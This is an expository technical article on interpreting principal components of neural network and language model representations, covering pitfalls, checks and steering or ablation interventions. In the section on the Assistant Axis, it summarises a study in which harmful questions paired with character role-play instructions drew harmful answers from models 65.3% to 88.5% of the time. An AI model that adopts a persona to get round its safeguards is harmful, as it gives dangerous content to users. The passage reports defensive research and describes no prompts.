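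This theory also doesn't cover Hinton's 1986 network, because the right answer depended on the combination of person and relation, which a linear network can't represent. The network's omission of sex is still consistent with the general principle, since the first person's sex did not help predict the answers.

### From simplified models to large language models

The argument for gender has four steps, some better supported than others. First, Korchinski and colleagues proved that an attribute with a strong, independent effect on word counts produces a large eigenvalue. Second, word embeddings keep the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which has been proven for a close approximation of word2vec. Third, the argument assumes that gender has one of the strongest effects among words for people. This is plausible, and Smirnov's embeddings are consistent with it, but none of these theoretical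 papers measured it. Fourth, the argument extrapolates from word embeddings to the hidden states of a large language model.

The argument for generation also assumes that generations are evenly spaced and that the association between any two depends only on the distance between them, since Karkada and colleagues' proof for ordered attributes requires both. Years meet these conditions fairly well, but generations may not, because parents and children probably appear together in text more often than siblings and their nephews do.

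Applying the deep linear theory to either attribute is an extrapolation. The proof assumes two linear layers and uncorrelated inputs, but a large language model has many nonlinear layers and strongly correlated inputs. Saxe and colleagues cite encouraging evidence from an earlier nonlinear network trained on the properties of animals and plants. It also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. But that network was tiny by current standards.

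The most direct evidence about language models comes from Karkada and colleagues, who examined hidden states in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Months formed a circle and years a curve, much as the theory predicts from word counts. Context also improved the fit. For example, "May" was out of place on the circle when the model saw only the month's name, probably because the word is also a verb, but it moved into position over successive layers when the prompt made clear that it was a month. The researchers did not test gender or generation in this way.

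Gemma also provided a counterexample. The theory predicts that the first component for the names of US states should vary slowly across the map, but in Gemma it separated names that the model splits into two tokens, such as "West Virginia" and "New York", from the others. Karkada and colleagues left this component out of their comparison, and the later components matched the predicted geographical patterns reasonably well. Word counts could explain those later components but could not have predicted which component came first.

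## When a leading component does not mean what it seems to

The first component for US states in Gemma tracked how the model splits the states' names into tokens rather than geography. Effects like this are common in language models, and some are large enough to hide every attribute a researcher might care about. Researchers can also misread a component because the data are smooth, the samples are uneven, or they named the component too hastily.

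### A shared mean and the length of a text

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the vectors in every word embedding they tested shared a large mean vector, between about a sixth and a half as long as the word vectors were on average. Centring removes this shared part. If a researcher skips that step, the first principal component may be little more than the direction of the mean.

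Suppose the network in the four-word example adds (10, −10) to every word, which moves father to (18, −5). Ordinary PCA gives the same components as before. Without centring, the first direction points within one degree of the new mean, (15, −6), and accounts for 97% of the average squared length. Father scores 18.6 on this direction, mother 16.3, son 16.0 and daughter 13.7, so the first direction no longer separates the words by gender.

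The direction of the mean can also carry information, such as text length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) found that two random comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.924 in the language model DeBERTa. Longer comments lay closer to the shared direction, with a correlation of 0.52 between a comment's similarity to the mean and the logarithm of its length. In BGE, a model built to embed sentences, the correlation was 0.60. To rule out differences in topic, the study cut the same 20,000 comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The average similarity in BGE rose from 0.452 for the shortest versions to 0.612 for the longest. Subtracting the mean did not fully remove the effect of length, because similarity in DeBERTa was then higher for very short and very long texts than for those in between. An axis that seems to run from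 casual to thorough answers may therefore partly measure their length.

The size of this effect varies between models. *SPARTA* (2025) found that, across 790 texts, one of the 768 coordinates of SONAR, another sentence embedding, had a correlation of −0.956 with token count. Randomly chosen coordinates had an average absolute correlation of 0.20. But *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested a different embedding on 4,410 examples and found no strong correlation between length and any coordinate or principal component.

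### Word frequency

Mu and Viswanath also plotted words by their scores on the first two components of several embeddings and found that both components reflected how common a word is. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) describes the same pattern in the sequence of word vectors that makes up a text. Words such as "the", "of" and "and" lie at one end of the first component, and rarer words with more specific content lie at the other. In that study, dropping the 100 most frequent words weakens this contrast but does not make the first component purely about topic. In language models, according to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), frequency shapes the stored embeddings throughout training, while semantic and grammatical structure appears early.

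In a set of kinship words, a component that tracks word frequency could easily be mistaken for one that tracks part of the generation structure. "Mother" and "father" are probably much more common than "grandmother" or "granddaughter", so this component would separate the middle generations from the oldest and youngest.

Mu and Viswanath's remedy was to subtract the mean and then remove the first few components, about one for every 100 dimensions. This usually brought the similarities between word vectors closer to human ratings. For GloVe embeddings, the rank correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.52 on a set of rare words, although it fell from 0.77 to 0.74 on another set. Accuracy on analogies such as king − man + woman changed by only 0.4% on average. Mu and Viswanath suggest that this is because subtracting one word vector from another already cancels part of the leading components. The same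 cancellation partly protects PCA on matched pairs, provided that the two words in each pair are about equally common.

### A few enormous values

In many language models, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five coordinates dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of four models. In the final layer of one model, XLNet, a single coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. Centring the data would remove these coordinates' large averages but not their variance, which was also large. They tracked a token's position and whether it was punctuation. When the researchers removed one of the 768 coordinates from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new similarities between tokens explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

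*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found related coordinates in the last layer of eight newer models. Each model had between 4 and 38 coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. In most of the models, these coordinates favoured common next words such as "the" and "in". An axis along them may therefore describe the word the model is about to predict, even if the researcher thinks it describes the word the model has just read.

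The most extreme values, called massive activations, occur in the middle layers on only a few tokens. The first token of a text often has one. Attention heads, the parts of the model that copy information between tokens, can attend to this token when they have nothing useful to copy, since it contributes almost nothing.

A single token of this kind can determine the first component. Suppose that one token in every 128 has a massive activation and lies 100 times as far from the others as an ordinary token typically lies from the mean. The difference between that token and the rest then contributes p(1 − p)Δ², or about 78 times the total variance among ordinary tokens. The first component would explain about 99% of the variance but would only separate the unusual token from the rest.

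Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a similar result for data without centring. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others align with the first. The squared length along the leading direction is then at least

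M + αR

If M is 50 times R, the leading direction accounts for at least 98% of the total, even with α = 0. To confirm the cause, the researchers blocked one early contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation did not appear, and the hidden states no longer collapsed onto a single direction.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect with centred data. In the middle layers of ten models, the first component explained 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They then recomputed the component without the first token of each text.

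| Model | First component, all tokens | First component, without first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Dropping the first token solved the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual start marker, a special token that opens each text. In the other cases, massive activations presumably also occurred on later tokens. Filtering hidden states by size can remove those. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of hidden states whose norms were more than five times the median, and the first component's share of the variance at one layer fell from 99.7% to 2.9%.

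The first component's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it was 5% in the stored embeddings, 93% in several middle layers and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed at around 4% to 5% throughout. Vision models can have the same problem. In DINOv2, the first component explained 96.2% of the variance among image patches, but only about 4% when the model had extra tokens to hold the extreme values.

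Delisle and Tan also tested what the first component could predict in eight of the language models. It explained 17% to 26% of the variance in a token's position, but at most 1.4% of the variance in its frequency. The other directions together explained more than 90% of the variance in frequency. These hidden states therefore still encode word frequency, but it doesn't account for their first component, although it does in many word embeddings.

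### What the usual corrections do to the ranking

Extending the four-word example shows how the corrections differ. Each word now appears twice, once at the start of a text and once later, and has a third coordinate that is 100 at the start and 0 elsewhere. Gender still has a variance of 8 and generation a variance of 2, but position has a variance of 2,500.

| Correction | First component | Second component | Third component |
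|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | Position (99.6%) | Gender (0.3%) | Generation (0.1%) |
| Standardising each coordinate | Gender (53%) | Position (33%) | Generation (13%) |
| Removing the first component | Gender (80%) | Generation (20%) | None |
| Leaving out words at the start | Gender (80%) | Generation (20%) | None |
| Whitening | Three-way tie | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |

Standardising divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that each has a variance of one. This puts gender first again. Position still ranks above generation, because standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, however little it contributes to representing the words. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising for comparing tokens, and found that it brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements. Its effect depends on the data. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*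 (2024) found that the rank correlation between similarities before and after standardising was usually between 0.86 and 0.98, but only 0.65 for LLaMA2 on one set of English sentences.

Removing the first component moves the others up without changing their order. This works well when the first component is known to be a nuisance, but if that component is gender, it deletes gender. Whitening divides each component by its own standard deviation, which removes the ranking, so it cannot be used to find a leading attribute.

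It is often simpler to choose suitable vectors from the start. Lu and colleagues left the first token of the prompt out of their averages, which probably helped them find a first component with a recognisable meaning.

### Waves from smooth data

Karkada and colleagues derived wave-like components for calendar years from word counts. PCA produces such components from any data in which items lie along a continuum and nearby items have similar representations, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

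Let c(d) be the dot product of the centred vectors of two items that are d steps apart, and assume that it depends only on d. The items' scores on a component form an eigenvector of the table of all these dot products. To see why waves are eigenvectors, multiply the table by the pattern cos(kx), where x is an item's position and k sets the frequency. The two items at distance d from x together contribute

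c(d)[cos(k(x − d)) + cos(k(x + d))] = 2c(d)cos(kd) · cos(kx)

Each contribution is a multiple of the original wave, so their sum is too. The eigenvalue is

λ(k) = c(0) + 2c(1)cos(k) + 2c(2)cos(2k) + …

If the dot product starts at 1 and halves with each step, a wave that repeats every 20 steps has an eigenvalue of 2.5, one that repeats every 4 steps has 0.6, and one that alternates at every step has 0.33. The slowest waves are therefore the leading components. This calculation is exact for a circle or an endless line. On a line with ends, the waves change shape slightly. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the corresponding result for physical systems that are statistically the same at every point.

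The blogger Konstantin (2012) made a list of 250 numbers from 50 random steps, then made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. The list had no rhythm, but the principal components of the copies were sine and cosine waves. Neuroscientists face this problem because brain signals are smooth and often slightly misaligned in time. Dyer and Kording (2023) comment on a study by Shinn of such "phantom oscillations" in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. They point out that very different datasets can have the same principal components. Their examples are a single cloud of points, several overlapping clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

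For an attribute such as age or generation, the second component is usually U-shaped, separating the middle from both ends. A smooth continuum would produce this component by itself, so its existence is not evidence that the network represents a separate attribute such as "working age" or "family responsibility".

The U-shaped component can also be misleading when it combines with the steady first one. The table takes a steady wave and a U-shaped wave of equal size and rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so the new axes are the two waves' sum and difference, each divided by √2.

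| Age | Steady | U-shaped | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| A quarter of the way | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Three quarters | −0.71 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Oldest | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The sum changes by 2.12 between the youngest and the middle, but by only 0.71 between the middle and the oldest. The difference changes more between the middle and the oldest. One axis therefore appears to measure age among the young and the other age among the old, although the underlying continuum has no turning point.

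This is an alternative explanation for Smirnov's two age components, which he attributed to the move from university to work. Nobody seems to have tested it. Its weakness is that in a smooth continuum, the steady wave usually has about twice the variance of the U-shaped one or more, so PCA would normally separate them. Something else would have to rotate the axes, such as some ages having more weight than others. This would happen if, for instance, the tokens for ages with few posts had shorter vectors.

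A researcher could test the two explanations by running PCA on the younger authors alone. If their language changes in one consistent direction until they start work, a single component should capture most of the change. If the pattern comes from smoothness, PCA should again produce a steady component and a weaker U-shaped one.

Some patterns are hard to explain as phantom oscillations. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers formed a spiral on the leading components, which could have been an artefact. Kitouni and colleagues note that in phantom oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency, and the lowest frequency explains the most variance. Their components also separated even numbers from odd ones. If the embeddings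 simply varied smoothly with the number, this distinction would come last, because it gives neighbouring numbers opposite scores. The distinction also makes sense physically, because nuclei with even numbers of protons or neutrons tend to be more tightly bound.

### Elhaik's critique of PCA in genetics

Eran Elhaik used colours to show how much sample sizes can affect an interpretation. In *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, each colour is a vector of its red, green and blue content. Red is (1, 0, 0), Green is (0, 1, 0), Blue is (0, 0, 1) and Black is (0, 0, 0), so Black is at a distance of 1 from each of the others.

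With equal numbers of each colour, the first two components explain almost 89% of the variance. On a plot of these two components, the three primary colours form a triangle with Black in the middle, 0.82 from each corner. The plot leaves out the third component, which runs from Black to the average of the other colours. A geneticist who saw populations arranged like this might wrongly conclude that the middle one is a mixture of the other three.

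Elhaik then varied the sample sizes. With 10 Red, 10 Green, 5 Blue and 200 Black samples, Blue appears only 0.07 from Black, while Red and Green are still about 1 away. Someone could infer from this that Black descends from Blue. With 300 Red, 200 Green, 300 Blue and 300 Black samples, Black is slightly closer to Green (0.77) than to Red and Blue (0.84).

Human genetic data gave similar results. In a sample of 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 Oceanians, the East Asians looked like a mixture of the other three groups. When the sample included 10 Europeans and 15 East Asians instead, the Europeans appeared on a line between Africans and East Asians. Elhaik concluded that researchers can use PCA to support almost any story about ancestry, and that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation.

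One argument for PCA is that increasing all the samples in proportion did not change the components in Elhaik's examples. McVean had already worked out in 2009 how uneven samples distort a plot. The lost information is also often easy to recover. In the example where Blue seems to coincide with Black, the third component holds 20% of the variance and clearly separates the two.

In an earlier study, *How do SNP ascertainment schemes and population demographics affect inferences*, McTavish and Hillis (2015) varied how they chose genetic markers in real and simulated data on European, African and Indian cattle. In one scheme, they took 80% of the markers from those that varied among European cattle. The bias changed how much variance each component explained and could distort estimates of how mixed a population was, but the relationships among the populations stayed largely the same, even when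 the bias was strong. Because markers correspond to the coordinates of a representation, the study does not answer Elhaik's point about the choice of items.

Elhaik's results are strong evidence against reading history from a two-dimensional plot, but weaker evidence against using PCA to describe variance. The same caution applies to neural networks. A plot of chatbot roles could show a rare type of role right beside an unrelated one because it omits the component that separates them.

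### Names and distractors

Even a stable component can get the wrong name. Researchers often name a component by looking at the items with the most extreme scores. *The Language of Approval* (2025) automated this for sentence embeddings of Reddit posts. A language model received the 30 highest-scoring and 30 lowest-scoring posts on a component and had to propose three interpretations, each with a name of at most five words. The instructions did not allow it to answer that the component had no clear meaning.

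Looking only at extreme items makes a weak relationship look strong. Suppose formality has a correlation of 0.5 with the scores of 10,000 posts on a component. Formality then explains only a quarter of the variance along the component. But if both quantities follow a bell curve, the 30 highest-scoring posts will be about 1.5 standard deviations more formal than average, and the 30 lowest-scoring posts about 1.5 less. Anyone who compares the two groups may well call the component "formality". Posts from the middle of the range would show that many don't fit that label.

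A component that combines correlated attributes can seem to fit several names. In the kinship example without "grandmother" and "grandson", the first component mixed gender and generation almost equally. Gender accounts for 68% of the variance along it, and generation accounts for 75%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the attributes are correlated in this set. A researcher who tested only one of these attributes would probably be satisfied with naming the component after it.

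Researchers looking for one attribute can also find an irrelevant one instead. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) examines methods for identifying which answers a language model treats as true without using labels. These methods present each question with both possible answers and look for a consistent pattern in how the two hidden states differ. One method takes the first principal component of the differences. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the methods tended to sort the questions by that word instead of by the correct answer. A fictional character's stated opinion could have the same effect.

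If correct answers and added words both divide the questions evenly, the first component tracks whichever has the more widely separated groups. A word that shifts both hidden states in a pair equally cancels in the difference, so to affect this component, the added word must have changed how the model represented the two answers relative to each other. Mahadik and Skapars reduced the risk of such distractors by hand-picking their personas.

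### Checks on an interpretation

A first test is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the items, run PCA again, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. Shuffling keeps the variance of each coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. In the earlier example of ten correlated attributes, the first component had a variance of 3.7, and shuffling would reduce it to about 1 in a large sample. The component that consists of a single enormous coordinate would keep its variance, which shows that it doesn't combine information from several coordinates. Shuffling does not expose waves, because smoothness is a kind of correlation. A better comparison for waves is artificial data in which similarity falls with distance at the same rate as in the real data.

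A second test is to resample the items with replacement, recompute the component, and measure how much its direction changes. If the items are tokens, whole conversations should be resampled together, because tokens from the same conversation are not independent. Another useful check is to change the mix of items deliberately, for example by halving the number of professional roles in a set of chatbot roles. If this changes the component a lot, the component's name should mention the mix.

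Repeating the analysis on other models, or on copies of the same model trained from different random weights, can rule out accidents of training. Two networks' coordinates have no shared meaning, so the comparison has to use the items' scores on the component, and the sign of those scores may differ between networks. Agreement between models does not rule out every artefact, because different models can share one. Massive activations dominated the first component in most of the models that Delisle and Tan tested, and any network that represents a continuum smoothly will tend to produce wave-shaped components.

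A component's name is more convincing when the researcher fixes the labels before looking at the scores and tests them on items that weren't used to choose the name. The candidates should include mundane properties such as word frequency, text length, position and number of tokens. Random directions provide a useful baseline. Those perpendicular to Delisle and Tan's first component explained only 2% to 8% of the variance in token position, so the component's own link with position is modest but real.

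Comparing a component with the mean-difference direction is also useful, but it can mislead when attributes are correlated. In the kinship example that mixes gender and generation, the first component is only 24 degrees from the difference between the male and female averages and 27 degrees from the difference between the older and younger generations, so both would look like good matches. Matched pairs make the comparison clearer because father minus mother and brother minus sister hold generation constant. Their shared direction is 46 degrees from the component, which is too far for "gender" to be an adequate name.

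## How to test whether a network uses a component

Even a correctly named component may have no effect on a network's output. Take the four kinship words again, with hidden states father (8, 5), son (6, 7), mother (4, 1) and daughter (2, 3), and suppose that the network's last step computes a single score from the two coordinates:

parent score = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The score is 2 for father and mother and −2 for son and daughter, so the network separates parents from children. Gender explains 80% of the variance, and a probe could recover it perfectly. But gender lies along (1, 1), and moving in that direction changes both coordinates equally, which leaves the score unchanged. The output depends only on the second component, which explains 20% of the variance.

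If the later layers turn a hidden state h into an output w · h, a shift of size α along a direction u changes the output by α(w · u). This change does not depend on the variance along u. (In a nonlinear network, w is the gradient of the output, and the expression holds only for small shifts.) PCA and probes use only the hidden states, so they give no information about w. A network may carry an attribute because another output depends on it, or because the inputs differ in it and training did not remove the difference. This may be one reason a name's position on An and colleagues' gender direction was an unreliable guide to biased predictions. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden states along it and observe the output.

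### Three interventions

Give the example network a second output, for choosing a pronoun:

"he" score = h₁ + h₂ − 9

This is 4 for father and son and −4 for mother and daughter. Let u be the gender component, (0.71, 0.71), and let μ be the mean of the four words, (5, 4).

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αu

Setting α = −5.66, the distance from the male average to the female average, moves the hidden state for father to (4, 1), the hidden state for mother.

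Ablation removes the part of the representation that lies along the direction, here by setting the score on the component to its average:

h′ = h − [u · (h − μ)]u

Father and mother both become (6, 3), and son and daughter both become (4, 5). The "he" score is then 0 for all four words.

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces its coordinate along the direction with that of another input, the source:

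h′ = h_base + [u · (h_source − h_base)]u

With father as the base and daughter as the source, the difference is (−6, −2), and its component along u is (−4, −4). The result is again (4, 1), which combines the generation of father with the gender of daughter.

| Change to "father" | Hidden state | "He" score | Parent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 5) | 4 | 2 |
| Steering, half dose | (6, 3) | 0 | 2 |
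| Steering, full dose | (4, 1) | −4 | 2 |
| Steering, double dose | (0, −3) | −12 | 2 |
| Ablation to the mean | (6, 3) | 0 | 2 |
| Ablation to zero | (1.5, −1.5) | −9 | 2 |
| Interchange with "daughter" along u | (4, 1) | −4 | 2 |
| Copying the whole state of "daughter" | (2, 3) | −4 | −2 |

If steering along a direction changes the output as expected, changing that direction is enough to change the behaviour. The network may not normally use the direction, however, as a study of grammar illustrates. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how often they appear in each structure. People and language models tend to repeat a structure they have just encountered, more strongly if it was unusual for the verb. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) gave Llama models several sentences with the same verb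 and structure, averaged the hidden states at the verb of the final sentence, and added the average to the hidden states for a new sentence. From the middle layers on, this shifted the models toward the structure in the examples.

The added vectors also contained readable information about how unusual the examples had been, and editing that information changed the size of the shift. But the unedited vectors did not produce the larger shift that should follow unusual examples.

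Ablation tests whether the network needs the information along the direction. A change in the output is evidence that it does, but no change is hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in other directions, tokens or layers. The result also depends on the replacement value. Some researchers leave μ out of the formula, which sets the coordinate to zero instead of its average. In the example, all four words then get a "he" score of −9, so the network would predict "she" even for "father". This ablation has removed something that all the words shared, but the result would make it look as if the direction had carried only maleness.

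An interchange tests whether the direction carries a particular value from input to output. It uses only coordinates that the network produced, so it is less likely than steering to create an extreme state. The combination of old and new coordinates may still be unusual, however.

Researchers can also set the coordinate to a value they choose. Zhou and colleagues reduced 2,200 of their vectors to 50 principal components and fitted a regression to find the direction that best predicted each verb's preference on a scale from 0 to 1. Normally, the more a verb favoured "to her", the more its vector pushed new sentences toward that structure. Replacing each preference b with 1 − b reversed this relation, and giving every verb the same preference removed it. This is good evidence that the direction carries the verb's preference, though the regression needed labels to find it.

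### Controls

A large enough push in any direction will change the output, so researchers compare the component with random directions of the same length, but this test is easy to pass. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction. If an output depends on the direction w, a random push moves it only about 1.6% as far as an equally long push along w. A component with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to w would move the output about six times as far as the random push, even though the component is nearly perpendicular to w.

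Random directions are even weaker controls for ablation. Each accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of the variance, so removing one barely changes the hidden state. Fairer controls are removing another component with similar variance or adding a random vector of the same length as the part the ablation removed.

Steering along other components can show whether the effect is specific to the first. If steering by the same amount along the mean-difference direction changes the output more than steering along the component does, the component may be mixing the attribute with something else. In the kinship example without "grandmother" and "grandson", the first component was 46 degrees from the gender direction. Each unit of steering along the component moves a hidden state 0.69 units along gender and 0.72 units along generation, so any output that depends on generation changes too.

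Researchers should test shifts of several sizes, and the distance between the two groups' averages is a natural unit. Shifting father by twice that distance gives it a "he" score of −12, three times as extreme as the score of any word in the set. Training does not expose a network's later layers to such states, so their response may have little to do with the attribute. An effect that grows steadily within the normal range is therefore more convincing than one that appears only with extreme shifts. Researchers also need to check that fluency, factual accuracy and performance on unrelated tasks do not change.

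### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues carried out several of these tests in their study of 275 chatbot roles. Explaining 70% of the variance among roles took 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B, but the first component ordered the roles similarly in all three models. The roles' similarities to that component had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. The later components agreed less. For the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

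The default assistant was also only 3% of the way in from one end of the roles' range on the first component, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine. This supports the researchers' interpretation of the first component as similarity to the assistant, but it doesn't show that the component affects behaviour.

For most of their interventions, Lu and colleagues used what they call the Assistant Axis, the mean-difference direction from the played roles to the default assistant. They told the models to play 50 assistant-like roles, such as lawyer or debugger, and then asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models typically answered as an AI that could help with legal advice or debugging. Steering away from the assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen often invented a human life, with a birthplace and years of work experience, while Gemma preferred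 nonhuman identities. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

A second test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the questions. Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced the rate, usually because the model redirected the conversation to something harmless instead of refusing. Steering away from the assistant raised it slightly. If steering had merely damaged the models, steering in opposite directions would be unlikely to have opposite effects.

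The researchers also tried a milder intervention, which they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

The vector v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is a minimum value. Capping raises the coordinate along v to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise changes nothing. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This reduction is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and minimum values and reported the best.

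The minimum value was close to the default assistant's average, so capping changed any hidden state that was even slightly less assistant-like than that. The results therefore suggest that moving away from the usual assistant persona contributes to the harmful answers. But the axis does not measure harmfulness, because "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, and a model playing a demon gives harmful answers more often than one playing an angel.

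Some of this structure seems to form before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered two base models, which had no assistant training, toward the assistant end. The models then completed "My job is to" more often with supportive, professional roles such as therapist or consultant, and less often with spiritual or religious callings.

### The language axis

Steering can work even when ablation at most layers does very little. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested seven language models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters on switching between English, Chinese and Spanish. For each pair of languages, the study computed 150 principal components at each layer from the hidden states of 10,000 to 20,000 sentences and their translations. As the language axis, it picked the component on which the two languages differed most, relative to the spread within each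 language. Because this component was chosen using language labels, it need not be a leading one.

The steering dose was a multiple of the average distance between the two languages along the axis. Steering Qwen 3.5-2B at layer 18 by five times this distance made its answers to English prompts 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. Steering toward English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%. Each of the six models that Srivastav tested at every layer could switch completely between English and Chinese at some combination of layer and dose, though the best layers varied.

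Random pushes made some of the larger Qwen models drift noticeably toward English. Without that control, one might have attributed the whole shift toward English to the language axis. Steering toward English also worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it in all eight comparisons that involved English. In Qwen 3.5-9B, for instance, 82.5% of attempts to switch from Chinese to English succeeded without repetitive output, compared with 6.6% of attempts to switch from English to Chinese.

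Ablation gave a less clear result. When Srivastav removed the axis from Qwen 3.5-2B in the early and middle layers, the model still answered Chinese prompts in Chinese, presumably because later layers can recover the language from other directions or other tokens. At the last layer, ablation cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. This ablation sets the coordinate to its average over both languages, yet the model mostly switched to English, which may be its default. Srivastav concludes that the axis is a useful part of a broader representation of language, and that removing it does not erase language identity.

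The study aimed to make Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese without lowering its accuracy, so it also measured side effects using 200 multiple-choice science questions.

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Correct answers | Valid answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 70.5% | 85.5% | 99.0% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 80.5% | 87.0% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

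Moderate steering mostly disrupted the format, and 92.5% of the answers with a valid format were correct. Strong steering would look completely successful to anyone who measured only the language. Strong enough steering in the later layers caused repetition or other failures in all 20 combinations of model and direction that Srivastav tested at every layer.

### Principal components against directions found with labels

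Few studies have compared how well the two kinds of direction control behaviour. Lu and colleagues repeated their interventions with the first component in place of the Assistant Axis. The two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layers, and steering along them had similar effects on role play and harmful answers. But in both Qwen and Llama, capping along the first component reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis.

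In another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, the default assistant did not lie at either end, and steering gave ambiguous results. These results are the clearest argument for using the mean difference instead, which avoids this problem because it points from the other roles to the assistant by construction. The researchers recommend it for this reason.

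Srivastav found the opposite ranking in Qwen 3.5-2B when comparing a principal component with contrastive activation addition, which derives its direction from the difference between contrasting examples, much like a mean difference. When both methods changed the hidden states by the same amount, the principal component switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for contrastive activation addition. From Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. The comparison covers only one model and one pair of languages, and the principal component was the best of 150 according to the labels.

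AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers far more concepts. Mean-difference directions were much better than the first component at recognising a concept in new texts. They were also better at steering models to write about it, though asking for the concept in the prompt worked better still. AxBench did not use labels to choose the component or to select items carefully. Together, these comparisons suggest that a principal component can be an excellent tool when other evidence has already established that it tracks the attribute, but that having the largest variance is not a good enough reason to choose one.

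### Removing gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a gender direction in word embeddings partly to remove it from words that should be neutral, such as the names of occupations. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that much of the bias survived. Words that had leaned toward the same gender before the removal were still close to each other, and a classifier could still recover which way each had leaned. For example, "nurse" was still near other words with feminine stereotypes, even though it no longer had a female score on the gender direction.

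If a component has a cosine similarity of c with the direction between two groups' averages, removing it leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the distance between those averages. With c = 0.71, 70% of the distance remains, which is often enough for a new probe to tell the groups apart.

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020. The method trains a linear probe to predict a property, removes the probe's direction from the representation, and repeats this with new probes until they do no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues then used it to test which properties language models rely on, an approach they called amnesic probing. They removed a property such as part of speech and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property predicted poorly how much removing that property hurt the model.

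INLP can remove many directions and so damage other information. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, which calculates the smallest change that makes the groups' averages equal. After that change, a linear probe trained in the usual way can't learn to tell the groups apart, but a nonlinear probe may still be able to. Suppose that men's scores on some axis are −3 and 3, and women's are −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, but squaring the scores separates them perfectly, and a neural network's layers can compute something like a square.

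Some recent work matches the groups' covariances as well as their averages, which would also remove the difference in spread between a group at −3 and 3 and a group at −1 and 1. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, used such a transformation to steer GPT-2-XL from biographies of men toward biographies of women. They gave the model the first eight words or word pieces of each of 250 biographies and let it write the rest, first without the transformation and then with it. To isolate the transformation's effect, they kept the random choices in the second version consistent with those that had produced the first. The most likely profession still changed in 40% of cases. An earlier study by Ravfogel and colleagues had reported the same side effect and attributed it to biases in the model and its training data.

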